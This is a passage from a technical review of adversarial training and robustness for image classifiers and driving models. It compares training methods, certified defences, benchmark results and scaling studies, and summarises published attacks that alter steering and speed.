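| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

With a budget of 24/255, standard training did no better than guessing, which scores 10% on ten classes. It reached 58.4% clean accuracy when the budget grew gradually from zero over the first 50 passes, as the theory predicts. Max-margin training tolerated an even larger limit without this gradual increase. Its main advantage was that it didn't require choosing the right budget in advance. At 8/255, it was barely ahead of standard training and well behind TRADES. The tests used PGD and adversarial examples transferred from other models,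 and these give weaker evidence than AutoAttack would.

### Learning from the mildest error

Zhang and colleagues address a different problem, that PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has made a mistake. The altered image can then end up deep in a region where the training images belong to another class, and the model must fit both classes in the same place. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal features of the two classes overlapped heavily after 20 PGD steps, but much less when PGD stopped at the first error.

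Their method, friendly adversarial training, keeps the budget but picks a milder example:

- If some perturbation within the budget makes the model prefer a wrong label by at least a small amount ρ, the method trains on the one with the *lowest* loss.
- If no perturbation within the budget fools the model, it trains on the one with the highest loss, like standard training.

The method runs PGD and stops τ steps after the first error, with τ usually between 0 and 3. Raising τ kept lowering clean accuracy, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2. Early in training, one or two steps are often enough to cause an error, so the examples are mild and take little compute. As the model improves, PGD needs more steps, so the examples get harder without a preset schedule.

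On a large CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues reported 89.3% clean accuracy with their method, compared with 87.3% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was almost the same (46.1% and 45.8%). Doubling the maximum perturbation in training to 16/255 gave 87.0% clean accuracy and 49.9% under PGD. They concluded that a network can be made robust without losing any clean accuracy, but they compared their networks only with other adversarially trained ones. Testing that claim requires a baseline with no adversarial training, which later tests included.

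### What each method trains on

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, with margins of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, and the budget is 0.5. For simplicity, assume the correct class's lead equals the margin at the original input and falls by 1 for each unit of distance towards the boundary. Max-margin training has a limit, d_max, instead of a budget. Ding and colleagues usually set d_max above the budget a standard method would use, so it is 1 here.

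| Margin | Standard training | Friendly training | Max-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Size 0.5, lead −0.4 | Size just over 0.1, lead just below 0 | Size 0.1, lead 0, plus the original |
| 0.4 | Size 0.5, lead −0.1 | Size just over 0.4, lead just below 0 | Size 0.4, lead 0, plus the original |
| 1.2 | Size 0.5, lead 0.7 | Size 0.5, lead 0.7 | The original only |

The methods differ most on the first input. Standard training pushes it five times as far as necessary to cause an error, while friendly and max-margin training both stop at or near the boundary. Those two methods differ on the third input, where no change within the budget causes an error. Friendly training therefore uses the worst correctly classified point, while max-margin training leaves the input unaltered because the input's margin already exceeds the limit. With a limit of 2, max-margin training would use the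 third input's boundary point, at a distance of 1.2.

The friendly column lists ideal values. With PGD steps of 0.125 (a quarter of the budget) and τ = 0, the search stops at 0.125 for the first input. It stops at 0.5 for the second because the model still classifies that input correctly at 0.375, so friendly training uses the same example as standard training for the second input.

### What later comparisons found

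Redgrave and Czajka used AutoAttack to retest standard and friendly training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and photographs of 200 bird species. Each cell shows the result for standard training first, then friendly training.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4%, 79.5% | 68.3%, 72.8% | 28.4%, 23.0% |
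| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 83.9%, 83.5% | 80.1%, 76.7% | 45.5%, 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0%, 58.3% | 47.1%, 49.9% | 14.8%, 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 57.4%, 63.0% | 50.7%, 55.1% | 17.2%, 15.5% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 34.6%, 53.2% | 27.8%, 44.0% | 4.6%, 5.6% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 37.4%, 60.7% | 30.8%, 51.4% | 5.7%, 7.8% |

Friendly training did better on clean images and at 1/255 in five of the six settings. At 8/255 it did worse in all four CIFAR settings, once by 21 points. So the milder examples mostly trade robustness to stronger changes for accuracy on clean and faintly altered images. That is reasonable for a developer who worries mainly about changes that people miss. But the two CIFAR-10 networks were still less accurate on clean images than without any adversarial training, when they reached 91.7% and 93.6%.

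Redgrave and Czajka's method also makes the examples milder, by leaving the most important pixels unaltered during training. An earlier method, PART, does nearly the opposite and reduces the budget for the *unimportant* pixels. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, both beat standard training on clean images and at 8/255, with robust accuracies of 35.1% and 34.9%. Because these nearly opposite methods helped about equally, part of the benefit may come simply from weakening the examples. On the larger network, standard training beat both at 8/255.

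*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) separates two margin-based training methods into their components to see which ones matter. The simpler method, published by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018, estimates the margin with one linear approximation. The other, DyART, finds the boundary with the FAB search and uses a more exact formula for how the margin changes with the network's weights. It also gives the most weight to the smallest margins, because enlarging one input's margin can shrink another's. All the networks below are VGG-16, and the tests used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

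| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear margin estimate | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| The same after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| The same, with a strong emphasis on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Linear estimate replaced by FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The fourth network looked the most robust under APGD, but AutoAttack fooled it on almost every image. Its 49.3% score under APGD was mostly due to that attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless say that the period of ordinary training and the emphasis on small margins help improve robustness, which only the APGD results support. Measuring the margin more accurately with FAB did not help by itself. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because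 of its more exact formula for changing the weights. The study did not include a network with standard adversarial training, so it cannot show whether maximising margins works better than the usual method.

Other work adjusts the search to each input without aiming for the exact boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) measures margins with DeepFool and sorts the training images into three groups. The 40% with the smallest margins get a budget equal to the largest margin in their group, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the rest get their group's smallest. Misclassified images get no perturbation. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead ranks images by the model's confidence, which takes no search to measure, and varies each image's budget around 8/255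 according to its rank. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) keeps the budget fixed but saves time by running PGD on only a quarter of each batch, chosen by margin.

### Training on perceptual distance

All of these methods limit the perturbation with a norm, so a network trained against faint pixel noise may still fail on a slight warp or a shift in colour. Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, replaces the norm in the min–max problem with LPIPS. The inner search is then for the image with the highest loss within a set LPIPS distance of the original.

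No simple formula can bring an image back within an LPIPS limit, so the search subtracts a penalty from the loss when the distance exceeds the limit. The version used for training skips the final correction, so some examples end up slightly outside the limit. That would be unacceptable in a test but does little harm in training, and skipping the correction makes the method nearly as fast as standard adversarial training. The LPIPS distance can be computed with a separate network or with the classifier itself. If the classifier is used, the distance measure changes as the classifier learns.

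Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of image change. The last column gives the share of images each network classified correctly under all five.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG data | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
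| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The LPIPS network was not trained on any of the five, yet its result on all of them together was more than two and a half times the next best. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to equally visible changes of different kinds having similar LPIPS distances but very different norms. An ℓ2 budget large enough to cover a slight warp would also allow glaring noise.

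A network trained on a single kind of adversarial example still did better against that kind than one trained perceptually. On CIFAR-10, the results also depended on which network was used for LPIPS. Perceptual training scored 21.9% on the combined test when it used the classifier's own features, about the same as the 21.4% from training directly on all four kinds tested there. It reached 27.8% with AlexNet's features, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 71.6%. Either version took about a quarter as long as training on the four kinds.

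The result does not extend to every change with a low LPIPS distance. A stronger perceptual search cut the ImageNet network's accuracy to 2.4%. LPIPS can also be fooled, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out, so it is an unreliable limit for the inner search. The kinds of change that people invent in a laboratory also differ from those that occur on a road. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to natural ones.

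A developer can also update the model when a new attack appears, rather than rely on one broad measure. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) builds on adversarial training because the attack in the training loop is easy to change.

### Training for a proof

Adversarial training with PGD may miss errors that a better search would find. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the loss PGD finds is a lower limit on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises a loss that may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training instead minimises an upper limit on the worst-case loss. If that limit is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model.

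The usual upper limit comes from range tracking, the crude calculation that certified only half of the true margin in the two-unit network. Certified training changes the weights until range tracking gives good results. Oddly, training with tighter limits tends to work worse, possibly because they make the loss jump abruptly as the weights change.

Pure range tracking costs a lot of clean accuracy, so current methods mix the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues begin with an adversarially trained "teacher" network and train a "student" of the same design on

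(1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher + α × range-tracking loss

The mismatch compares the student's probabilities on an adversarial example with the teacher's on the original image. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the two networks compared as follows:

| | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |

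The student's accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 4 points lower under AutoAttack, but it has a guarantee for nearly two-thirds of the test images that no future search can overturn. The teacher's provable accuracy is "about 0%", based on only ten images. The verifier couldn't settle any of them within 1,000 seconds, so the images may well be safe.

### Smoothing with noise

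Randomised smoothing provides a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's internals. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as one that adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent label. A small perturbation can only slightly change how often each label comes up, so a label with a clear majority will remain the most frequent.

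Cohen and colleagues made this precise in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading label has probability p above one-half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below σ × z can change the output. Here z is the number for which a normally distributed value has probability p of falling below the point z standard deviations above its mean. In the toy example, (2, 1) lies at distance 1 from the boundary. With σ = 1, the noise leaves it on the correct side 84% of the time, so z = 1. The guaranteed distance is therefore 1, which equals the true distance to the boundary.

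For a real network, p can only be estimated, which takes many runs. If the network gives 100 noisy copies the same label, a tester who accepts a 0.1% risk of error can conclude only that p is at least 0.933, which certifies a distance of 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies, the distance rises to 3.2σ. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that both the remaining risk and the thousands of runs per image make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. It uses networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, so a single run gives a guarantee with no risk of error. But *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

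Smoothing affects training because the original network has to recognise noisy images. Developers either add noise to the training images or use another network to remove noise before classification. The Laplace-bridged paper lists results for a smoothing method that is designed for ℓ1 and uses a different kind of noise. At an ℓ1 size of 0.5, the method certified 12.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the network had trained on clean images and 60.4% when it had trained on noisy ones. None of this requires adversarial examples, but searching for them afterwards is still useful for checking how far the guaranteed distance falls short of the real one.

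### Uses besides training

Developers can keep the adversarial examples they find as regression tests and rerun them on every new version of the model. A failure shows that an update has brought back an old error. A pass is much less informative because the new version has its own decision boundary and nearest errors, so developers also need to search it for new examples. *MemLoss* (2025) uses old examples in training, combining those from earlier training passes with the current ones.

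Margins can also help a detector identify suspicious inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the fact that a small perturbation cannot move an input far past the boundary. The toy score changes by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance. If an attacker can move an input by at most 0.2, the score changes by at most 1, so any input that crosses the boundary ends up with a score between −1 and 1. A detector that flags every score in this range catches all such attacks, regardless of the method used to find them.

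The detector also flags unaltered inputs that lie in the range, and it misses attacks large enough to push inputs past it. Adversarial training reduces the false alarms by moving clean inputs away from the boundary. The training may be necessary anyway, because according to *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), the margin identifies vulnerable inputs well in robust models but provides little information in models without adversarial training, where nearly all inputs are vulnerable.

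Finally, developers can use a search to decide which model to keep. Scionis and colleagues compare finished models by their whole robustness–perturbation curves. Developers may also need to choose among versions from a single training run, since robustness on new images can start to fall while the training loss is still improving. Brooks and colleagues therefore tested each version on 1,024 adversarial images and kept the best one. They also compared selecting DyART networks by clean accuracy with selecting them by robustness to APGD. The network selected by clean accuracy scored 84.9% on unaltered images and 0.01% under AutoAttack, while the one selected by robustness scored 72.8% and 33.2%.

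## How much protection does this training give, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training gives a model partial protection. When an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the best adversarially trained models misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images, while models with ordinary training misclassify nearly all of them. Adversarial training also sacrifices some accuracy on unaltered images and requires many times more computation than ordinary training.

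### Progress on the standard benchmarks

Most published scores come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the starting point on CIFAR-10 as 44%, scored by Madry and colleagues' model. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reached 63.6% by adding a million generated images to the training data. By 2023, larger networks and up to 50 million generated images had raised the record to 71%.

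*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) then reached 73.7% with a network trained on 500 million samples. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) raised the score to 75.28% without retraining the network. This is the highest score among the 98 models for this setting in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reached 74.97% with a model that has higher clean accuracy, 95.8% against 93.6% for *MeanSparse*.

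For each channel (a group of the network's internal values that respond to the same pattern), MeanSparse computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 2 and the cut-off is 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2 and a value of 2.5 stays the same. This removes many of the small internal changes that a perturbation causes. However, the replacement has a gradient of zero in that range, which can hinder a gradient-based search for adversarial examples. An adaptive search is therefore a better test of the extra 1.6 points than AutoAttack alone.

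On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half as large. The top model in VanillaBench has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% accuracy on clean images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher robust accuracy, 71.0%, for a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned web images. The largest adversarially trained networks before it had about 200 million parameters.

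### How much clean accuracy is lost?

Papers on robust models usually give clean accuracy but not what the model would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel fills this gap for 186 RobustBench models in four settings. The comparison scores come from several places:

- the best, the median and the top-ten median of the ordinary models on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, with and without models that used extra training data
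- the best ordinary model up to the year in which each robust model appeared
- an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody had published a score for the same one.

The table shows averages for each setting. The last three columns give the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Setting | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Against the best | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
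|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The matched comparison is fairer because the best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in much more than adversarial training. For example, the ImageNet record of 91% belongs to a large model trained on images and text together. If we compared a robust ResNet-50 with it, we would attribute the effect of their different designs to adversarial training. Matching by year hardly changes the result, since the best ordinary CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020.

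Of the 184 matches that Bunzel found, 94 use stand-in networks, and one of these seems to be a mistake. Bunzel lists the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its baseline. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in network's score on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high, and the 14 points from exact matches are a better estimate.

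The comparison is probably also wrong in the other direction, because many robust CIFAR models learned from millions of generated images, while the ordinary models used only the original 50,000. With the same extra data, the ordinary models might have scored higher.

The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because all 30 matches are exact and 29 of the robust models used no extra data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a direct experiment with a similar result. Three ImageNet networks scored between 80.4% and 82.7% on clean images with ordinary training, about 10 points more than the same networks scored with adversarial training.

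Whether the added robustness justifies losing 8.5 points of accuracy on clean images depends partly on how often attacks happen. On the ImageNet averages, the ordinary model classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly and almost none of the attacked ones, while the robust model classifies 73.1% of clean images and 46.7% of attacked ones correctly. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Few systems face attacks that often, so the case for adversarial training in a vehicle has to rest on the severity of the errors attackers could cause rather than their number.

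### Why do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is, because some of the patterns that help a model classify clean images are also easy for an attacker to change. Suppose one robust feature predicts the right label 90% of the time, while hundreds of weak features together predict it 99% of the time, and a perturbation within the budget can reverse all the weak ones. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the weak features and reaches 99% accuracy, but a robust model has to ignore them, so it stays at 90% however much training data it has.

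TRADES, a training method introduced in 2019, splits the errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs are misclassified even without a perturbation, and others are classified correctly but lie close enough to a decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can change the result. For the top CIFAR-10 model, the parts are 6.4% and 18.3%. A weight, β, sets how much training emphasizes reducing the second part. A poorly chosen β can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also fell, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

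A shortage of training data explains another part of the loss. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.2% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 56.9% | 62.6% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 73.6% |

Both rows rise by about 17 points. The network was a transformer, a design that needs a lot of data, so other designs may gain less. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that much of the loss seen in practice is avoidable. It doesn't refute Tsipras and colleagues, whose argument is about the loss that remains when data is unlimited.

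In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) traces part of the problem to the network's last layer. This layer usually scores each class by multiplying the image's features, a list of internal values, by a reference list for that class and adding up the results. An alternative is to pick the class whose reference list is nearest to the features in ℓ2 distance. In an ImageNet network, Wang found that the features typically point about 67° away from the reference for the correct class. If both lists have length 1, the usual score is cos 67°, or about 0.39, and the distance is about 1.1. Shifting the features by 0.1 can change the score by 26% but the distance by only 9%. Wang argues that this greater sensitivity helps the usual layer separate similar classes but also makes it easier to fool.

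The argument has a gap because, if all the reference lists have the same length, the nearest one always has the highest score, so both rules give the same label for every input. The percentages therefore can't explain a difference in robustness by themselves. Wang did find that a network trained with the distance rule kept high accuracy under small perturbations without adversarial training. But that test used only APGD, which can badly overestimate robustness, as it did for the margin-trained networks of Brooks and colleagues.

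### Training time and overfitting

With ten search steps per image, a training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The figure is slightly below eleven, the number of gradients computed, because the search steps don't need gradients for the weights. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run. In one of the runs by Debenedetti and colleagues, a network with 266 million parameters trained for more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, data-centre chips from 2017. Ordinary training would have taken under two days if it needed a ninth of the computation.

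Some of this computation is avoidable. Wang and colleagues train mostly on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, using a single search step, and then briefly on full-size images, using three steps. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points.

Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of its size. The most robust networks are large, however, which can make them hard to run in a vehicle with limited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer can halve a network's size without losing robustness by using about 10% more computation in training.

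Long training can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. A network can lower its training loss by bending the decision boundary around each training image separately, which widens the margins of those images but not those of new images.

A common remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on a separate set of adversarial images, as Brooks and colleagues did. Another is label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully certain of the correct label. More varied data also helps, because the network can no longer memorize each image. Wu and colleagues, who trained on 50 million generated images, used the last version of the network without early stopping.

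### Would more computation solve the problem?

Two studies trained many CIFAR-10 networks to find out how robustness grows with scale. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks. They varied the network's size, the loss, the activation function, the number of search steps from 1 to 10, the length of training, and whether training included a million generated images. They then took the best network at each level of computation and fitted the formula

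robust accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01

Because the exponent is only 0.01, doubling the computation gives a relative gain in accuracy of 0.7%. A hundred times as much computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only 62.8%.

Their best network reached 60.1%, and within a year Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.7%. The formula therefore describes the results of one set of training recipes, not the highest score possible. Those recipes may not have been at their best either, because Debenedetti and colleagues got only 59.9% when they copied the 2021 setup that had scored 63.6%.

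Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the amount and quality of the data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, from generators of seven quality levels. Their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other values come from fitting the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For perfectly realistic images, they convert this remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

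Reaching the predicted plateau by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, or about a month on one such GPU at full speed. The prediction therefore extends the curve to a billion times more computation, and to better generated images than any of the generators produced. The formula fits the networks they trained very well, but that is weak support for such a long extrapolation.

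### When the picture no longer shows its label

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some altered images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, labelled the altered versions. The three people then labelled the originals.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If people also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because at most one of the four gave the original label and no person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance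 because a horse now looked like a deer.

The match between the two figures is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The sample was very small, with only three testers, all members of the research team. The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the human score too high, if anything. But people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the *original* versions of the 2,629 images, so the perturbations account for only part of the shortfall. The images also came from an attack on one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often, so the share of invalid images could change as networks improve.

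The invalid images are a problem for the 8/255 budget whether or not the plateau is real. They make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and a model is marked wrong for classifying them by what they show, such as a visible deer in an image still labelled "horse". Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Invalid images can also occur in training, where they would teach the model to classify a visible deer as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this happens. It would reduce clean accuracy too, which is another possible explanation for the trade-off.

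A perturbation that changes what people see is also far from least-perceptible. Developers who want protection against hidden changes have good reason to use a smaller perturbation budget on images this small, or to set the budget separately for each image. Max-margin and friendly training already partly adjust for each image, since they stop near the decision boundary.

Later results do not show whether the plateau exists. Scores on CIFAR-10 are about 75%, too far below 90% to test it. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues beat the previous record by 11.4 points by scaling up both the network and the data, so slow progress on CIFAR-10 does not mean that scaling has stopped helping on other datasets.

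### Does the protection carry over to other changes?

Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations guarantees only a little robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. A model that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 8/255, because no single value can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ2 length. But the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large. A perturbation of that size can change one value by half its range, which is more than any change used in training.

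In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured how much protection carries over in practice. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including colour changes, shifted pixels and changes within an LPIPS limit. Each attack was run at 20 strengths, giving 180 tests per model. To make the tests comparable, they divided the model's accuracy on each one by that of a small network trained on the same attack, then multiplied by 100. A model with 30% accuracy therefore scores 50 if the small network has 60%.

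The best average score was 67.8, so a good general defence kept about two-thirds of a specialist's accuracy. The best worst-case score was 3.3. A specialist can't exceed 100% accuracy, so every model had at least one attack that cut its accuracy to 3.3% or less, when guessing would get 10%. The worst case over 180 tests is a harsh standard, and adding more tests can only lower the score, but it matters because an attacker who can choose the method will look for this weak point.

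Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best score was 38.5 against elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image, and 50.4 against finer shifts of individual pixels. The three models with the best worst-case scores had only about 72% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 88.9% for the model with the best average score.

Robustness transfers better between norms in newer ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but their network beat earlier ℓ∞-trained ones by about 14 points under ℓ2 and 13 under ℓ1. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the network's design and training improved robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, and improved it even more for kinds the network had not trained on.

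Hardened networks remain vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), searches that could alter at most 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image cost an ℓ∞-trained network most of its accuracy. Talluri (2026) tested ten models in *AUTO-ART* and reports that worst-case robustness across several kinds of perturbation was 23.5 points below the average.

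The usual ways to raise a benchmark score do not reliably improve worst-case performance. When Dai and colleagues trained networks against LPIPS-limited attacks, adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic distortion while improving against everything else.

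## What have searches found in driving models, and which defences were tested?

Unlike benchmark classifiers, which label one small picture at a time, driving models receive a stream of images and output steering angles, lists of objects or planned paths. In 2026, researchers showed that small digital changes to those images can turn a safe planned path into one that leads to a collision, mostly when they had access to the model's gradients. Some defences have greatly reduced the errors in tests, but none of those described here was tested against a search designed to defeat it.

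### Errors without a decision boundary

A steering model has no decision boundary, so test results depend heavily on how large an error the tester counts as a failure. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) changed one model's steering by more than 3.5° in 96% of frames, but by more than 28° in only 45%. The tester also needs a reference output to measure the error against. *UniAda* used the model's own output on the unaltered frame, so a change that happened to correct a steering mistake would still count as an error.

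An object detector can make two kinds of error. Missing a stop sign lowers its recall, the share of real objects it finds. Reporting an object that isn't there lowers its precision, the share of its boxes that are right. A search must target one of these errors or assign a weight to each.

A planned path is a list of future positions. Harm is usually measured as the average distance between the original and altered positions, but this ignores direction. Shifting every position by 1 m gives the same score whether the shift is forward, which makes the car arrive slightly early, or sideways, which may put it in the next lane. A more useful test is whether the planned path runs into another road user.

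Driving models also receive frames in sequence. An open-loop test uses recorded frames, so the model's output doesn't affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a simulated car and so changes the next frame. A brief error may then disappear as the car steers back, or grow as the car drifts into situations the model wasn't trained on.

A search that makes a new perturbation for every frame has only a fraction of a second for each. A universal perturbation is instead a single pattern, computed in advance, that works on most frames. It is usually weaker than a perturbation made for one frame. Suppose a steering output depends on two pixel values, with a gradient of (3, 4) in one frame and (3, −4) in the next. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, separate perturbations can raise the output by 0.7 in each frame. With a shared perturbation, changing the second value raises the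 output in one frame and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the average gain is at most 0.3. A shared perturbation that has to work on every frame must also be at least as large as the smallest one that works on the most resistant frame.

### One pattern for a whole clip

UniAda is a white-box search for a universal perturbation that makes a model steer right and speed up at the same time. It sums the losses over all frames of a recorded clip and gives more weight to the control on which it has made less progress. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames.

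| Model | Clips | Largest change per value | Average steering change | Average speed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 2/255 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 2/255 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 5/255 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

The cap on each value is the study's only numerical measure of visibility. A change of 2 levels is below the threshold at every brightness under the formula given earlier, but a change of 5 levels exceeds it in mid-tones. The simulated results are therefore the better evidence of hidden changes.

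CILRS and CILR learned to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. MotionTransformer learned from real driving and also receives optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. The search left the optical flow unaltered, but a car would compute it from the altered frames, so MotionTransformer's smaller errors are weak evidence that its design is more robust.

Comparisons with other searches also show how easily a test can miss the danger. The one-step fast gradient sign method changed CILRS's steering by only 1.0° on average, which would have suggested that the model was safe. A stronger search that made a separate perturbation for each frame reached 16.6°, and a version of UniAda that attacked only the steering reached 23.7°. The full UniAda, which attacked both controls with one pattern shared across frames, reached 29.2°. That pattern was within the per-frame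 search's budget for every frame. The per-frame and steering-only searches must both have stopped well short of the worst case, and UniAda may have too.

A pattern computed for one model is much less effective on another. Zhang and colleagues tried patterns made for CILRS on CILR, a closely related model, and describe the transfer as weak. They tested the patterns only on recordings, so it is unknown how a car would have responded.

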